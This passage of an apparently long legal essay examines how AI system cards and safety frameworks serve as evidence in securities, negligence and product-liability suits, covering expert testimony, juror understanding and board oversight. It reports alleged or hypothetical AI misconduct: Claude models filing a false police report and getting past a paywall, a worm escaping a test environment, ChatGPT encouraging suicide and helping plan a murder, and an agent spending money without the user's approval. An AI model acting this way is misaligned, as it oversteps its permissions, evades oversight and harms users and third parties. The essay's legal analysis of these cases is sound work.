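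A lawyer could show a jury that passage beside the "low, but still not negligible" biological risk in Anthropic's September system card, and make it look as if the company had told customers one thing and investors another. But the card grades the risk left after safeguards, while the passage in the filing is about how bad a disaster could be. Suppose the chance of a disaster is one in a million per year and the damage would be $10 trillion. The average loss would be $10 million a year, the chance would be low, and no insurer could pay the claim. (These figures are invented. Anthropic gives none in the card's grade.)

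The word "catastrophic" can also mislead investors, because it has a different meaning in the filing than in California's law. Under the law, a risk can qualify as catastrophic if one incident could cause $1 billion in property damage. The disaster described in the filing, which would exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover, would have to be far larger, since insurers have paid tens of billions of dollars after a single hurricane. An investor who applied the filing's meaning to the company's Californian disclosures would overestimate most of the risks in them, and one who applied the law's meaning to the filing would underestimate the danger it describes.

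The filing also carries more legal risk than the card. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can usually recover from the company for a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving scienter. This encourages the company to include more warnings, but warnings also carry risk, and the nonprofits cited this warning in court two days after Anthropic filed the amendment.

A warning can also mislead by presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court applied that rule to Google's parent company, which had warned investors about possible security problems. The investors alleged that it already knew of one. The nonprofits allege that a Claude model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and that another got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. If those allegations are true, a filing that said only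 that Anthropic's models "could" act without permission could be challenged as misleading for the same reason.

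## Safety documents as evidence of reasonable care

A deception suit requires a false or misleading statement, but someone injured by an AI system can also sue for negligence or over a defective product. In those suits, even an accurate safety document can hurt the developer, because describing a danger shows that the company knew about it.

### What an injured person has to prove

In a negligence suit, the injured person must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused a foreseeable kind of harm. A company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who never used the product (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). *Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026) says causation may be the hardest part to prove, because a model's answers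 vary and several people may make decisions between the answer and the injury.

A design-defect claim is about the product rather than the company's conduct. Depending on the state, the plaintiff may have to show that the product was less safe than a consumer would expect, that its risks outweighed its usefulness, or that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a "product". In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that software usually wasn't considered one unless it was part of a physical object.

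Suppose Anthropic's biology and chemistry filters fail for a weekend, during which Mythos 5.1 helps someone make a chemical weapon that injures people. The victims' lawyer could show what the company knew by quoting Anthropic's judgment on CB-1 in the September system card. The card's description of the filters would show that the precaution was feasible. Other developers' cards might show that such filters are normal in the industry, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would show that the company had committed to maintaining them. Anthropic's lawyer could use the same documents to show how much care the company usually took. A weekend's failure isn't necessarily negligent, since it might come from a fault that nobody could have expected and that engineers fixed as fast as they could.

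### The tugboats without radios

Developers will often argue in their defense that they did what the rest of the industry did. The best-known decision rejecting that defense is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals case. The tugs in that case had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the storm warnings, and the barges they were towing sank. Many other tugs had no radios either, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners negligent. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

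Hand later expressed the reasoning as a formula, in a 1947 case about another barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose better monitoring of a model would cost $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 0.5% to 0.1%. The monitoring would prevent an average of $4 million in losses a year, so leaving it out would be negligent even if no other developer had it. If it cut the chance only from 0.2% to 0.1%, it would prevent an average of $1 million in losses a year, and leaving it out would be reasonable.

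Juries seldom do this arithmetic, and they couldn't do it with current safety documents. A developer could fairly call either starting risk "low," although only one makes the company negligent.

### What courts did in 107 cases

Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, studied how courts have used standards, a term they apply to everything from regulations to a company's internal policies. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for decisions that discussed industry or technical standards in connection with liability or defective design. They read the results and kept 107 cases in which the court discussed the standard's relevance in some depth. Many of the cases involve products such as machinery, ladders and vehicles.

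Hurwitz and Lu's main finding is that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive, and non-compliance is rarely enough by itself. This is their judgment from reading a sample of cases that they say is neither comprehensive nor large enough for statistical analysis. They also disclose that ChatGPT drafted their account of the cases from their summaries and outline, and that they then revised it. At least one error remains, in a footnote that merges a Pennsylvania case with a New York one and attributes the result to a Michigan court. The main finding is still credible because it agrees with *Hooper* and standard summaries of American tort law, but a lawyer should look up any individual case before citing it.

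The survey's typology lists questions that courts tend to ask about a standard. The table gives an example of each question and applies it to an AI safety document.

| Question | What one court did | Applied to a safety document |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim is it? | Pennsylvania's supreme court barred evidence of compliance in design-defect cases, because it draws attention to the maker's conduct | A jury might never hear that the developer followed its framework |
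| What is the standard meant to prove? | A court let jurors consider international standards, but not as an automatic test of breach | A card may prove knowledge of a risk without proving carelessness |
| Where did it come from? | A court treated an electric company's internal standards as evidence, but gave a government permit condition more force | A voluntary policy counts for less than a legal duty |
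| Does it apply to this defendant? | A court excluded a standard on hammers because jurors might think it bound the person using one | Advice to hospitals may not bind the developer |
| When did it appear? | A standard from 1975 could not by itself prove what an industry knew in 1974 | The version in force at the time matters |
| Has an expert applied it properly? | A court criticized an expert who had not consulted a relevant test | A score needs a witness who can connect it to the injury |
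| Does a statute give it special force? | Michigan's supreme court applied a law shielding makers of federally approved drugs | No such shield exists unless a legislature creates one |

The purpose of the evidence can decide whether a jury hears it. Hurwitz and Lu list seven purposes: to establish a duty, to show a breach or defect, to show that a precaution was feasible, to show what people knew, to blame the victim or another user, to test a company's claims about its product, and to set damages. A standard written after an accident is poor proof of what the maker should have known, but one appeals court let a plaintiff use one to show that a safer design had been possible.

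A company that cites a standard in its defense may still lose. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a crash involving the company's driver-assistance system, Tesla wanted to cite the SAE taxonomy, which investors had used against Cruise. Tesla argued that its system was only "Level 2," which requires the driver to supervise at all times. The judge allowed the evidence, but in August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. Hurwitz and Lu also discuss a class action over Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" name, in which the plaintiffs use the taxonomy to argue that the company promised more than it delivered.

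### Whether voluntary standards already bind developers

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force because courts use them to decide what is reasonable. Its main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a supplement on generative AI, NIST suggests that developers devise a plan to halt work on any system that poses an unacceptable risk. The paper concludes that having such a plan is now the accepted standard of practice and that a company without one would be liable for the resulting damage. It also says that many AI companies already appear to be in breach of a duty of care.

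They agree with Hurwitz and Lu that voluntary documents can matter in court before any legislature adopts them. Both rely on *Hooper*, so neither would excuse a developer just because its competitors were equally careless.

They disagree over how much a missing plan would prove. Based on the 107 cases, a judge might let the jury hear about NIST's suggestion but would be unlikely to treat it as a rule. A developer could answer that NIST calls its framework voluntary and lets companies apply it as they see fit. The plaintiff would also have to show that a halting plan would have prevented the injury, which is plausible after an escape from a test environment but much less so after bad medical advice. Hurwitz and Lu add that an industry's customs are persuasive because they reflect long experience, and AI standards are too new to reflect much.

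"Legal force" is therefore accurate only in the sense that a jury may weigh the recommendations as evidence, since a company that leaves out a recommended step does not automatically breach a duty. The claim about existing breaches is also dated, because it relied on a 2024 review of company policies, and most of the frameworks METR examined in 2025 gave conditions for halting a release.

### When a company's own policy is used against it

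Company lawyers also worry about their clients' own promises. Och warns that a plaintiff can recast language about best practices as "a self‑imposed duty that the organization failed to meet." She still advises companies to have AI policies, but to make them realistic and be able to show that staff follow them.

The survey partly supports this fear. Courts generally treated internal policies as relevant but not decisive, and a company's departure from its own safety practice could be evidence of negligence if it increased the risk. In one cited case, Massachusetts prosecuted a company after its truck backed into a police officer and killed him. The truck lacked the backup alarm that the company's safety policy called for, and the jury could consider this.

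A policy is harder to turn into a separate legal duty toward outsiders. A plaintiff usually has to show that someone relied on the company's promise or that the company increased the danger in carrying it out. In a case about genetically modified corn, a federal court refused to find that the seed company Syngenta had taken on a duty through its alleged undertaking to follow an industry policy, though the plaintiffs there had suffered only financial losses. The victims of the imaginary chemical attack would probably never have read Anthropic's policy, so they would struggle to prove reliance. They could still use the policy as evidence of what reasonable care required.

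Not promising a safeguard also protects a company less in a negligence suit than under SB 53, California's disclosure law. Suppose one developer promises a filter and lets it lapse for a weekend, while a rival neither promises nor builds one. Under SB 53, only the first developer has broken its framework. But someone injured by the rival's model could use the first developer's framework to show that a filter was feasible, and under *Hooper* the rival could not defend itself merely by saying that few others had one. The rival would still have one advantage, because the plaintiff could not show the jury that the rival had broken its own promise.

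SB 53 could also make written safety promises legally riskier for developers. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, violating a safety statute can establish a lack of care if the legislature meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, a plaintiff could argue that a developer that violates its framework also violates a safety statute. No court appears to have ruled on this. A developer would reply that the legislature left the penalties to the attorney general. The plaintiff's argument would also do little to help the family of a single chatbot user, because the statute concerns catastrophes.

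### What the jury may see

Hearsay rules usually keep out statements made outside court, but they let a plaintiff use the defendant's own statements against it. A plaintiff can therefore introduce a developer's system card fairly easily. The developer can't use the same rule to offer its card as proof that its tests went well, and will usually need a witness whom the other side can question. If the plaintiff shows the jury only the most damaging page, the developer can ask the judge to admit any other part that fairness requires, such as a correction two pages later. The judge can also exclude a document that is much more likely to mislead the jury than to help it.

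The rules give more protection to later safety improvements. In federal court, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence forbids a plaintiff from using a measure adopted after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. Without that rule, a company might put off a repair for fear of seeming to admit fault. The plaintiff may still use the measure for other purposes, such as proving it was feasible if the company denies that. California's protection is narrower. The state's supreme court held in 1974 that it doesn't cover strict product-liability claims, so a jury in a California state court may hear about an improvement that a federal jury would not.

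AI developers change their safeguards so often that judges will have to draw these distinctions regularly. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a model that writes a computer worm during a company's tests. The worm escapes and damages machines worldwide, and they thought the company could be liable. OpenAI's July tests came close to that example. If Hugging Face sued in federal court, it could not use OpenAI's improved August monitoring to prove that the July monitoring was careless.

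OpenAI's calculation that the August system would have raised an alarm before the breach is harder to classify. Many courts admit a company's analysis of an accident but exclude the repairs that followed, and OpenAI's analysis would help Hugging Face prove causation. The warning that OpenAI missed on June 27 came before the breach, so Rule 407 would not keep it out of evidence. OpenAI also could not escape liability just by saying that its models acted on their own, because California's AB 316 rules out that defense, as *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) points out.

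### The chatbot suits

The best-known early case over a chatbot ended before any court decided what reasonable care required. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, after her teenage son died. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage and let the main claims proceed. Hurwitz and Lu cite reports from January 2026 that the parties had settled this and related suits through mediation, on undisclosed terms. They note that such settlements may slow the development of precedent even while companies change their products to avoid more suits.

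Families have continued to sue OpenAI. In June, a Canadian mother sued the company and Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. These suits include claims of negligence, product liability and wrongful death (Gibson, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026).

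Other plaintiffs blame specific advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another plaintiff's allegation that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan his murder. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled in any of these suits on whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

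OpenAI's Preparedness Framework fits such cases poorly because its thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model could encourage a suicide without coming near any of them. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, is more relevant. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, relied on it in an amended complaint that October, alleging that OpenAI had loosened its instructions on conversations about suicide before he died. If that is right, the earlier instructions are useful evidence because they show a precaution the company once thought worth taking. Rule 407 would not exclude them, since they predate the death and the change did not improve safety.

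A system card could help either side in a lawsuit. Suppose a company reports that its model responded safely in 99% of test conversations about self-harm. The company could present this as proof of careful testing. The family's lawyer could reply that if a million such conversations take place each week, the company knew to expect about 10,000 unsafe responses a week. The score would also be weaker evidence of care if the tests used single messages and the harm developed over months of conversation. The company could not easily argue that the card had warned the user, because few teenagers read system cards.

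### Judging an AI agent by its features

Yao proposes a test that would spare jurors most of this statistical evidence. It applies to agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Under the "Reasonable Agent Standard," a court would ask whether the developer had built in four features:

- **Confirmation:** the agent describes any high-risk action and gets the user's approval before taking it.
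- **Visible uncertainty:** the agent shows its sources and how confident it is when someone may rely on its advice.
- **Checks on the goal:** the system regularly verifies that the agent is still doing what the user wanted.
- **Records:** the developer or operator keeps logs that nobody can secretly alter.

Yao gives the example of a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the Davos economic forum. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. A juror doesn't need training in machine learning to see whether the agent asked the man before committing the money. Coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI already ask permission for some technical actions, which helps to show that an agent could feasibly be built to ask before spending.

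Yao argues that a court can verify whether the features are present from the code, the logs and the interface. This is convincing for confirmation and records, but less so for checks on the goal, because Yao asks only for "proportionate" checks at foreseeable points of high risk and somebody still has to decide what is proportionate. A feature can also be present and fail. For example, people who see fifty confirmation boxes a day may approve them all without reading. Yao acknowledges this problem and notes that nobody has yet tested the standard against court decisions. A court that asked only whether OpenAI had alerts would also miss that the company failed to act on the one in June.

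*Hooper* is a reason not to make the list a complete defense, since a court could still find that reasonable care required more. The features would work better as evidence. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes something closer to this, with courts examining an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care when they divide responsibility among developers, operators and users.

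The company that a victim is most likely to sue often controls the logs that would show what happened. Yao's best idea is to let a court treat missing or selective logs as evidence of defective design, or require the company to prove its account of events. Companies would then have less to gain from keeping poor records, and a jury could see that a log was missing without understanding the model.

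## Expert witnesses and what jurors understand

Jurors can see without help that a log is missing, but they will need a witness to explain most of a system card. Suppose the victims of the imaginary chemical attack sue Anthropic in a US federal court and the case goes to trial. Their lawyer has to obtain the records behind the card, persuade the judge to admit them, and find an expert who can explain them and withstand cross-examination. The jurors then decide what the evidence means, under the judge's instructions.

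### Getting the card into court

Anyone can download the September card, but an expert who has seen nothing else can do little more than repeat it. The victims would have to request the test transcripts, grading rubrics and filter logs behind it in discovery, the stage when each side can demand the other's records. Anthropic would probably answer that many of these are trade secrets, and it has a good safety reason to keep the details of weapons tests out of public files. According to Dellefave (2026), a litigator who has summarized federal guidance for judges on AI evidence, courts can seal records, limit who may read them, or have the judge inspect them in private. The victims would need a subpoena for the unpublished RNA sequences from one of the biology tests, because Dyno Therapeutics, which holds them, isn't a party to the suit.

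The hearsay rules will let the victims use the card more freely than Anthropic can. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), issued in March in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, suggests how strict a judge may be. The law firm WilmerHale had investigated OpenAI's 2023 dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let OpenAI's witnesses testify that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had investigated independently. She also excluded a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general, partly because nobody from that office would be in court to answer questions. Applying the same approach to Musk, she barred him from using a former OpenAI executive's social media posts about leaving the company, but let him use a deposition in which Helen Toner, a former director, discussed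 an article she had co-written.

Outside reviews of AI safety could have the same problem. If Anthropic wanted jurors to hear that METR had reviewed one of its risk reports and agreed with it, it should expect to call someone from METR as a witness.

### Whether an evaluation passes Rule 702

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert must be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side calling the expert must also show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether a method can be and has been tested, whether other specialists have reviewed it, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the field generally accepts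 it. Judges have wide discretion over how much weight to give each factor.

If the weapon were a virus, the victims' expert might want to tell jurors that Mythos 5.1 matched some of the best biologists in the US job market. The expert would rely on Dyno's RNA test, in which the model's average score beat three-quarters of 57 people. Dyno could repeat the test if Anthropic still has the model in the same form, and Dyno's rubric for people gives the judge a standard to examine. Peer review is a weaker point because Dyno has not published its sequences, and Dellefave advises lawyers to attack AI evidence if reviewers never saw the underlying code and data. As for acceptance, most large developers now test their models for dangerous abilities, but specialists who think such tests are worth running can still disagree about what a score means.

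The error rate is the hardest question because the term covers two things. With only eight attempts, the model's average could have come out somewhat higher or lower by luck, and a statistician can estimate by how much. The earlier calculation about fifty refusals in a row also deals with luck. But a judge would also want to know how often a pass leads to the wrong conclusion about whether a model can replace a weapons expert, and nobody has measured that. Measuring it would require a set of models already known to be able or unable to do so.

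An expert cannot tell jurors how much a pass should change their minds without real figures for how often capable and incapable models pass the test. In an invented example, 90% of the models that could replace a scarce expert would pass, and so would 60% of the models that could not. A pass is then 1.5 times as likely from a capable model as from an incapable one, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Someone who had put the chance that the model was capable at 10% should raise it only to about 14% after a pass. A failure would be four times as likely from an incapable model, and should lower the 10% to under 3%. This is what Anthropic means by a "necessary but insufficient" indicator.

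The expert also has to connect the test to the case. For example, scores from the helpful-only version are poor evidence of what help an attacker got from Fable 5.1 while its filters were working. Dellefave makes a similar point about error rates, which can differ between a laboratory's database and the people a system is used on.

Anthropic's judgment about the threshold would be easier to attack than the score. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so. If an Anthropic scientist testified that the model's faults keep it below CB-2, the victims' lawyer could ask what rule connects the faults to the threshold, and the company has not published one. The scientist could reply that experienced specialists make these judgments case by case, and courts often accept experience as a basis for an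 opinion. OpenAI would have a harder time defending testimony that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, because the company had admitted that it had no robust test for that ability.

Many judges would let the jury hear these opinions and leave the weaknesses to cross-examination. Gonzalez Rogers did this with Musk's damages expert, who attributed 50–75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. She wrote that the question was whether his method was unreliable or lacked enough data, not whether she agreed with him. She found that he had explained the estimate adequately. Hurwitz and Lu found that disputes over industry standards are often disputes over evidence, and a dispute over a capability threshold could easily become a dispute over evidence too.

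In the original chemical case, each side could question the other's expert about the three chemists' split ratings. The victims' lawyer could also ask why most people in the exercises had used an earlier version of the model.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk's suit went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He alleged that OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission and enriched insiders, with Microsoft's help. Safety was an issue in the case because the mission was to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit.

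Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was Musk's only expert on the technology, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026). His report covered the power of AI, its risks, the possibility of catastrophe, and the incentives to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks) despite the risks. OpenAI asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to exclude all of it, but she excluded only the opinion on catastrophe. Russell had not assessed OpenAI's safety practices, but she held that his testimony could help jurors decide whether the company had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. When OpenAI complained that his opinion on incentives was based on "nothing more than Russell's say-so," she answered that he had long experience in the field and had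 cited evidence of massive private investment.

Gonzalez Rogers excluded Russell's opinion on catastrophe because of the probabilities it relied on. At a hearing in March, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had put the risk to humanity's existence at 1% to 3% a year over ten years, Local News Matters reported. Compounded over the decade, that is a chance of roughly 10% to 26%. The lawyer argued that the figure had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for their families. Musk's lawyers said Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that there was a risk, and confirmed that he did not adopt the figures as his own. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that an expert can't simply pass on other people's claims, and that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the value of an opinion based on unsupported probabilities.

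An expert testifying about a system card could make the same mistake by reading out a developer's scores without analyzing them. Experts may rely on data that others collected, if specialists in the field reasonably do so, but they have to form their own opinion.

On April 30, the two sides argued over how much the judge had excluded. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had prepared a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophic event, and he argued that her ruling covered only numerical estimates. That was a fair reading of her reasons, but her order had excluded the whole opinion. She told him that Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026), she said, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," but added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

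The jurors therefore heard Russell, who charged $5,000 an hour, describe less drastic dangers. These included discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and psychosis among chatbot users, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He also said that whichever company developed AGI first would have a very big advantage. When he mentioned Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's lawyers asked the judge to strike the remark as irrelevant, AI Law Wiki reports.

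The safety evidence that was easiest to follow came from David Schizer, a law professor and former dean of Columbia Law School, who testified about how nonprofit boards should behave. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer attacked him for knowing nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied, correctly, that he didn't need to know about it to evaluate a board's responsibilities. Jurors likewise don't need to know what a safety review would have tested to understand that someone skipped it and lied about it.

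The nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed Musk's claims.

The jurors decided the case on the basis of a legal deadline, so they never had to decide whether Russell was right, and their short deliberation isn't evidence that they misunderstood him. The trial is better evidence of how courts decide what is relevant. Musk's claims depended on promises about a charity, so the judge could treat most questions about AI's dangers as a distraction. If Hugging Face sued over the July breach, the strength of OpenAI's test environment would be a central issue, and a judge could hardly exclude evidence about it.

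Even then, a jury might not decide the case. The California attorney general's suit over the breach relies partly on the Unfair Competition Law. The state's supreme court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury under that law, even when the state seeks civil penalties.

### How jurors handle technical evidence

No published experiment appears to have tested jurors on a system card. Dellefave repeats a common worry that jurors will assume "if a computer said it, it must be true," but adds that it is hard to be sure because attitudes toward science and experts have changed. The closest research is on forensic science, where jurors must also interpret a number from a laboratory they can't inspect.

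William Thompson and Eryn Newman (2015) asked 541 people recruited online to judge a criminal case in which an expert had compared either DNA or shoeprints. The expert gave the strength of the match as the chance of a coincidental match, as a likelihood ratio, or in words. Stronger DNA evidence led to more guilty verdicts in all three formats, but stronger shoeprint evidence did so only when the expert gave the chance of a coincidental match. Many people also misread the testimony, for example by mistaking the chance that a random person would match for the chance that someone other than the defendant was the source.

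Jurors could easily make that mistake with an evaluation. In the invented example, 60% of incapable models pass the test. But a juror who initially saw a 10% chance that the model was capable should still put the chance that it is incapable at about 86% after it passes.

Kristy Martire and colleagues (2013) gave 494 people a summary of a theft trial in which an expert's evidence supported guilt weakly, moderately or strongly. People who read the weak evidence tended to become less sure that the defendant was guilty, especially when the expert used words rather than numbers, perhaps because they expected a prosecution expert to have stronger evidence. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 counts as weak support on the scale that British forensic scientists have used, so jurors who heard about a pass with that ratio might wrongly conclude that the model was safer than they had thought.

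Jurors may also miss flaws in a test's design. Bradley McAuliff and colleagues (2009) described a psychologist's study to 248 adults eligible for jury service, giving different groups versions with different flaws. They rated the study lower if it had no control group, but not if some other difference between the study's groups could explain the result, or if the experimenter could have influenced it. Jurors might similarly notice that Dyno's virus-shell test had no human scores for comparison, but miss that when Mythos 5.1 improved on the RNA test, Anthropic had given it more time, more tokens and an older model's graded attempts all at once.

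An opposing expert could point this out, but that may not work as well as courts assume. Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera (2008) found that an opposing expert made mock jurors more skeptical of all the expert testimony but no better at spotting a flawed study. In a civil suit, general distrust of experts usually favors the defendant, because the plaintiff has to prove the case.

Valerie Hans and colleagues (2011) found more encouraging results. They showed 480 people from a jury pool a videotaped trial with testimony on mitochondrial DNA, a subject about as unfamiliar as a virology benchmark. On the whole, the jurors understood the testimony moderately well, and those who had taken more math and science courses did better.

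At the end of a trial, the judge tells jurors that they may accept or reject an expert's opinion and should consider the reasons for it. The judge may also tell them to use a document for one purpose only, such as deciding what Anthropic knew. Robert and Veda Charrow (1979) asked 35 people called for jury duty in Maryland to paraphrase 14 of California's standard instructions, and the paraphrases left out a great deal. In a second experiment, people paraphrased plainer versions better. Cheryl Thomas (2010) tested 797 jurors at English courts after a simulated trial. Only 31% fully understood the judge's spoken directions in the terms the judge had used, and a written summary raised that to 48%.

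Jurors' trouble with percentages and hidden flaws probably extends to system cards, which call for the same reasoning. Research on medical tests has found that people reason better with counts than with percentages, so it may help if an expert says that 21 in 10,000 attacks succeeded against OpenAI's Astra rather than that it resisted 99.79% of them. Other findings are less certain to apply. DNA analysts can use large databases to calculate the chance of a coincidental match, and AI evaluators have nothing similar. Most of the experiments also used short written cases, without the jury discussion and days of testimony in a real trial. Many jurors will also have used a chatbot and are likely to arrive with opinions about AI, while few people have opinions about mitochondrial DNA.

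### Help for the judge

Judges can struggle with the same ideas. In a survey of 400 state judges by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001), only 4% clearly understood the term "error rate" as used in *Daubert*.

Federal judges' main aid is the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which they receive from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency. The fourth edition has 1,682 pages, according to the legal blogger Bexis, and includes a new guide to AI, the *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025). Baker and Hobart write that judges don't have to be programmers, but "need to know good questions to ask," such as whether someone is using an AI model for its intended purpose, and whether the jury or judge deciding the facts understands the model's limits.

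Much of the guide concerns evidence that an AI system produced, such as a face-recognition match, whereas a system card is evidence about an AI system. The guide's questions are still useful for system cards. A judge who asked whether a test suited the lawyer's purpose in citing it would soon learn that Anthropic itself doubts the value of its DNA-screening test. But Dellefave expects no landmark ruling to settle AI evidence in general, because every system differs. Developers also release new models every few months, so a ruling on one card may be little help with the next unless the tests stay the same.

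The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, published an article objecting that scientists with direct ties to plaintiffs' lawyers drafted parts of the manual's new edition. Dellefave notes that the section on judges as gatekeepers for AI has drawn less attention than the chapter on climate science.

A judge can also hold a tutorial before trial, in which both sides explain the technology, as is common in patent cases. In 2018, Judge William Alsup held one on climate science in a suit against oil companies and gave both sides a list of questions. Before the parties argue about the scores in a system card, a tutorial could at least establish what "helpful-only" means and which model the developer tested.

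Rule 706 lets a judge appoint an expert, whom both sides may question and, in most civil cases, must pay. In the best-known example, a federal judge handling suits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists in 1996. Two years later they reported finding no good evidence that the implants caused the diseases in question. An AI developer might release several models in that time. Judges also rarely appoint experts. In a Federal Judicial Center survey from the early 1990s, only about a fifth of the federal trial judges who responded had ever done so. Lawyers dislike losing control of the evidence, and jurors may defer too readily to a witness the judge has chosen.

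European courts rely more on neutral experts. In England, an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the side paying them, and a judge can make both sides share one expert or have rival experts testify together. Civil trials there almost never have a jury. In France and Germany, the judge usually appoints the expert. The EU's new product liability directive covers software put on the market after December 9, 2026. It requires member states to let courts order a company to present its evidence in an easily understandable way, if the cost is proportionate. A court could use that power to make a developer explain its system card in terms the judge can follow.

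### Who is qualified, and who is independent

Many of the people who know most about frontier AI tests work, or used to work, for the companies that run them. In *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI called Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist," who works on how to deploy advanced AI safely. He testified that the company was deeply committed to safety. On cross-examination he admitted that he had held OpenAI equity worth more than $10 million, Local News Matters reported. Musk had called Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI after it decided to dissolve her safety team. She testified that the company would find it difficult to achieve its mission without that kind of work. American judges seldom exclude witnesses for having a financial stake or a grievance. They leave jurors to weigh such motives, which requires no technical training.

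Academics are more independent of the companies, but they are rarely neutral either. In March 2023 Russell put his name to an open letter that urged AI developers to stop work on their most powerful systems for six months, so a developer's lawyer could portray him as a campaigner. Academics also seldom have access to the helpful-only models or unredacted measurements behind a system card, unless a court orders it.

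Outside evaluators such as METR have some of that access, but they depend on developers for it and may hesitate to testify against them. A federal judge can excuse an unwilling expert from testifying about a study that no party to the suit requested, but in a suit against OpenAI, that protection wouldn't cover an assessment OpenAI had requested. Staff at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation might be the most credible witnesses, but federal employees generally need their agency's permission to testify in private suits.

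A plaintiff can solve part of the problem by dividing the testimony among experts from different fields. A statistician who has never worked on AI can explain what fifty refusals in a row do and don't rule out, and a toxicologist can say whether the model's advice would have helped someone make a weapon. It is harder to find an outsider who can judge whether the testers got the best performance out of the model. If the expert had never done that work, Anthropic's lawyer would probably point out how hard the company's own researchers find it.

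## What boards of directors receive and what they owe

Unlike a juror, a company director can question the people who ran the tests, and can do it before anyone is hurt. But directors can ask only about what reaches them, and several groups will have condensed a test result before a developer's board sees it.

### From the test to the committee at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs deeper testing. If the model has crossed it, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report, which covers how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works, what risk remains and any notable gaps in the information.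 The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

The chief executive, or someone he designates, receives the recommendation, makes the final decision and may accept the residual risk. The chief executive also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster," because leadership can decide without it.

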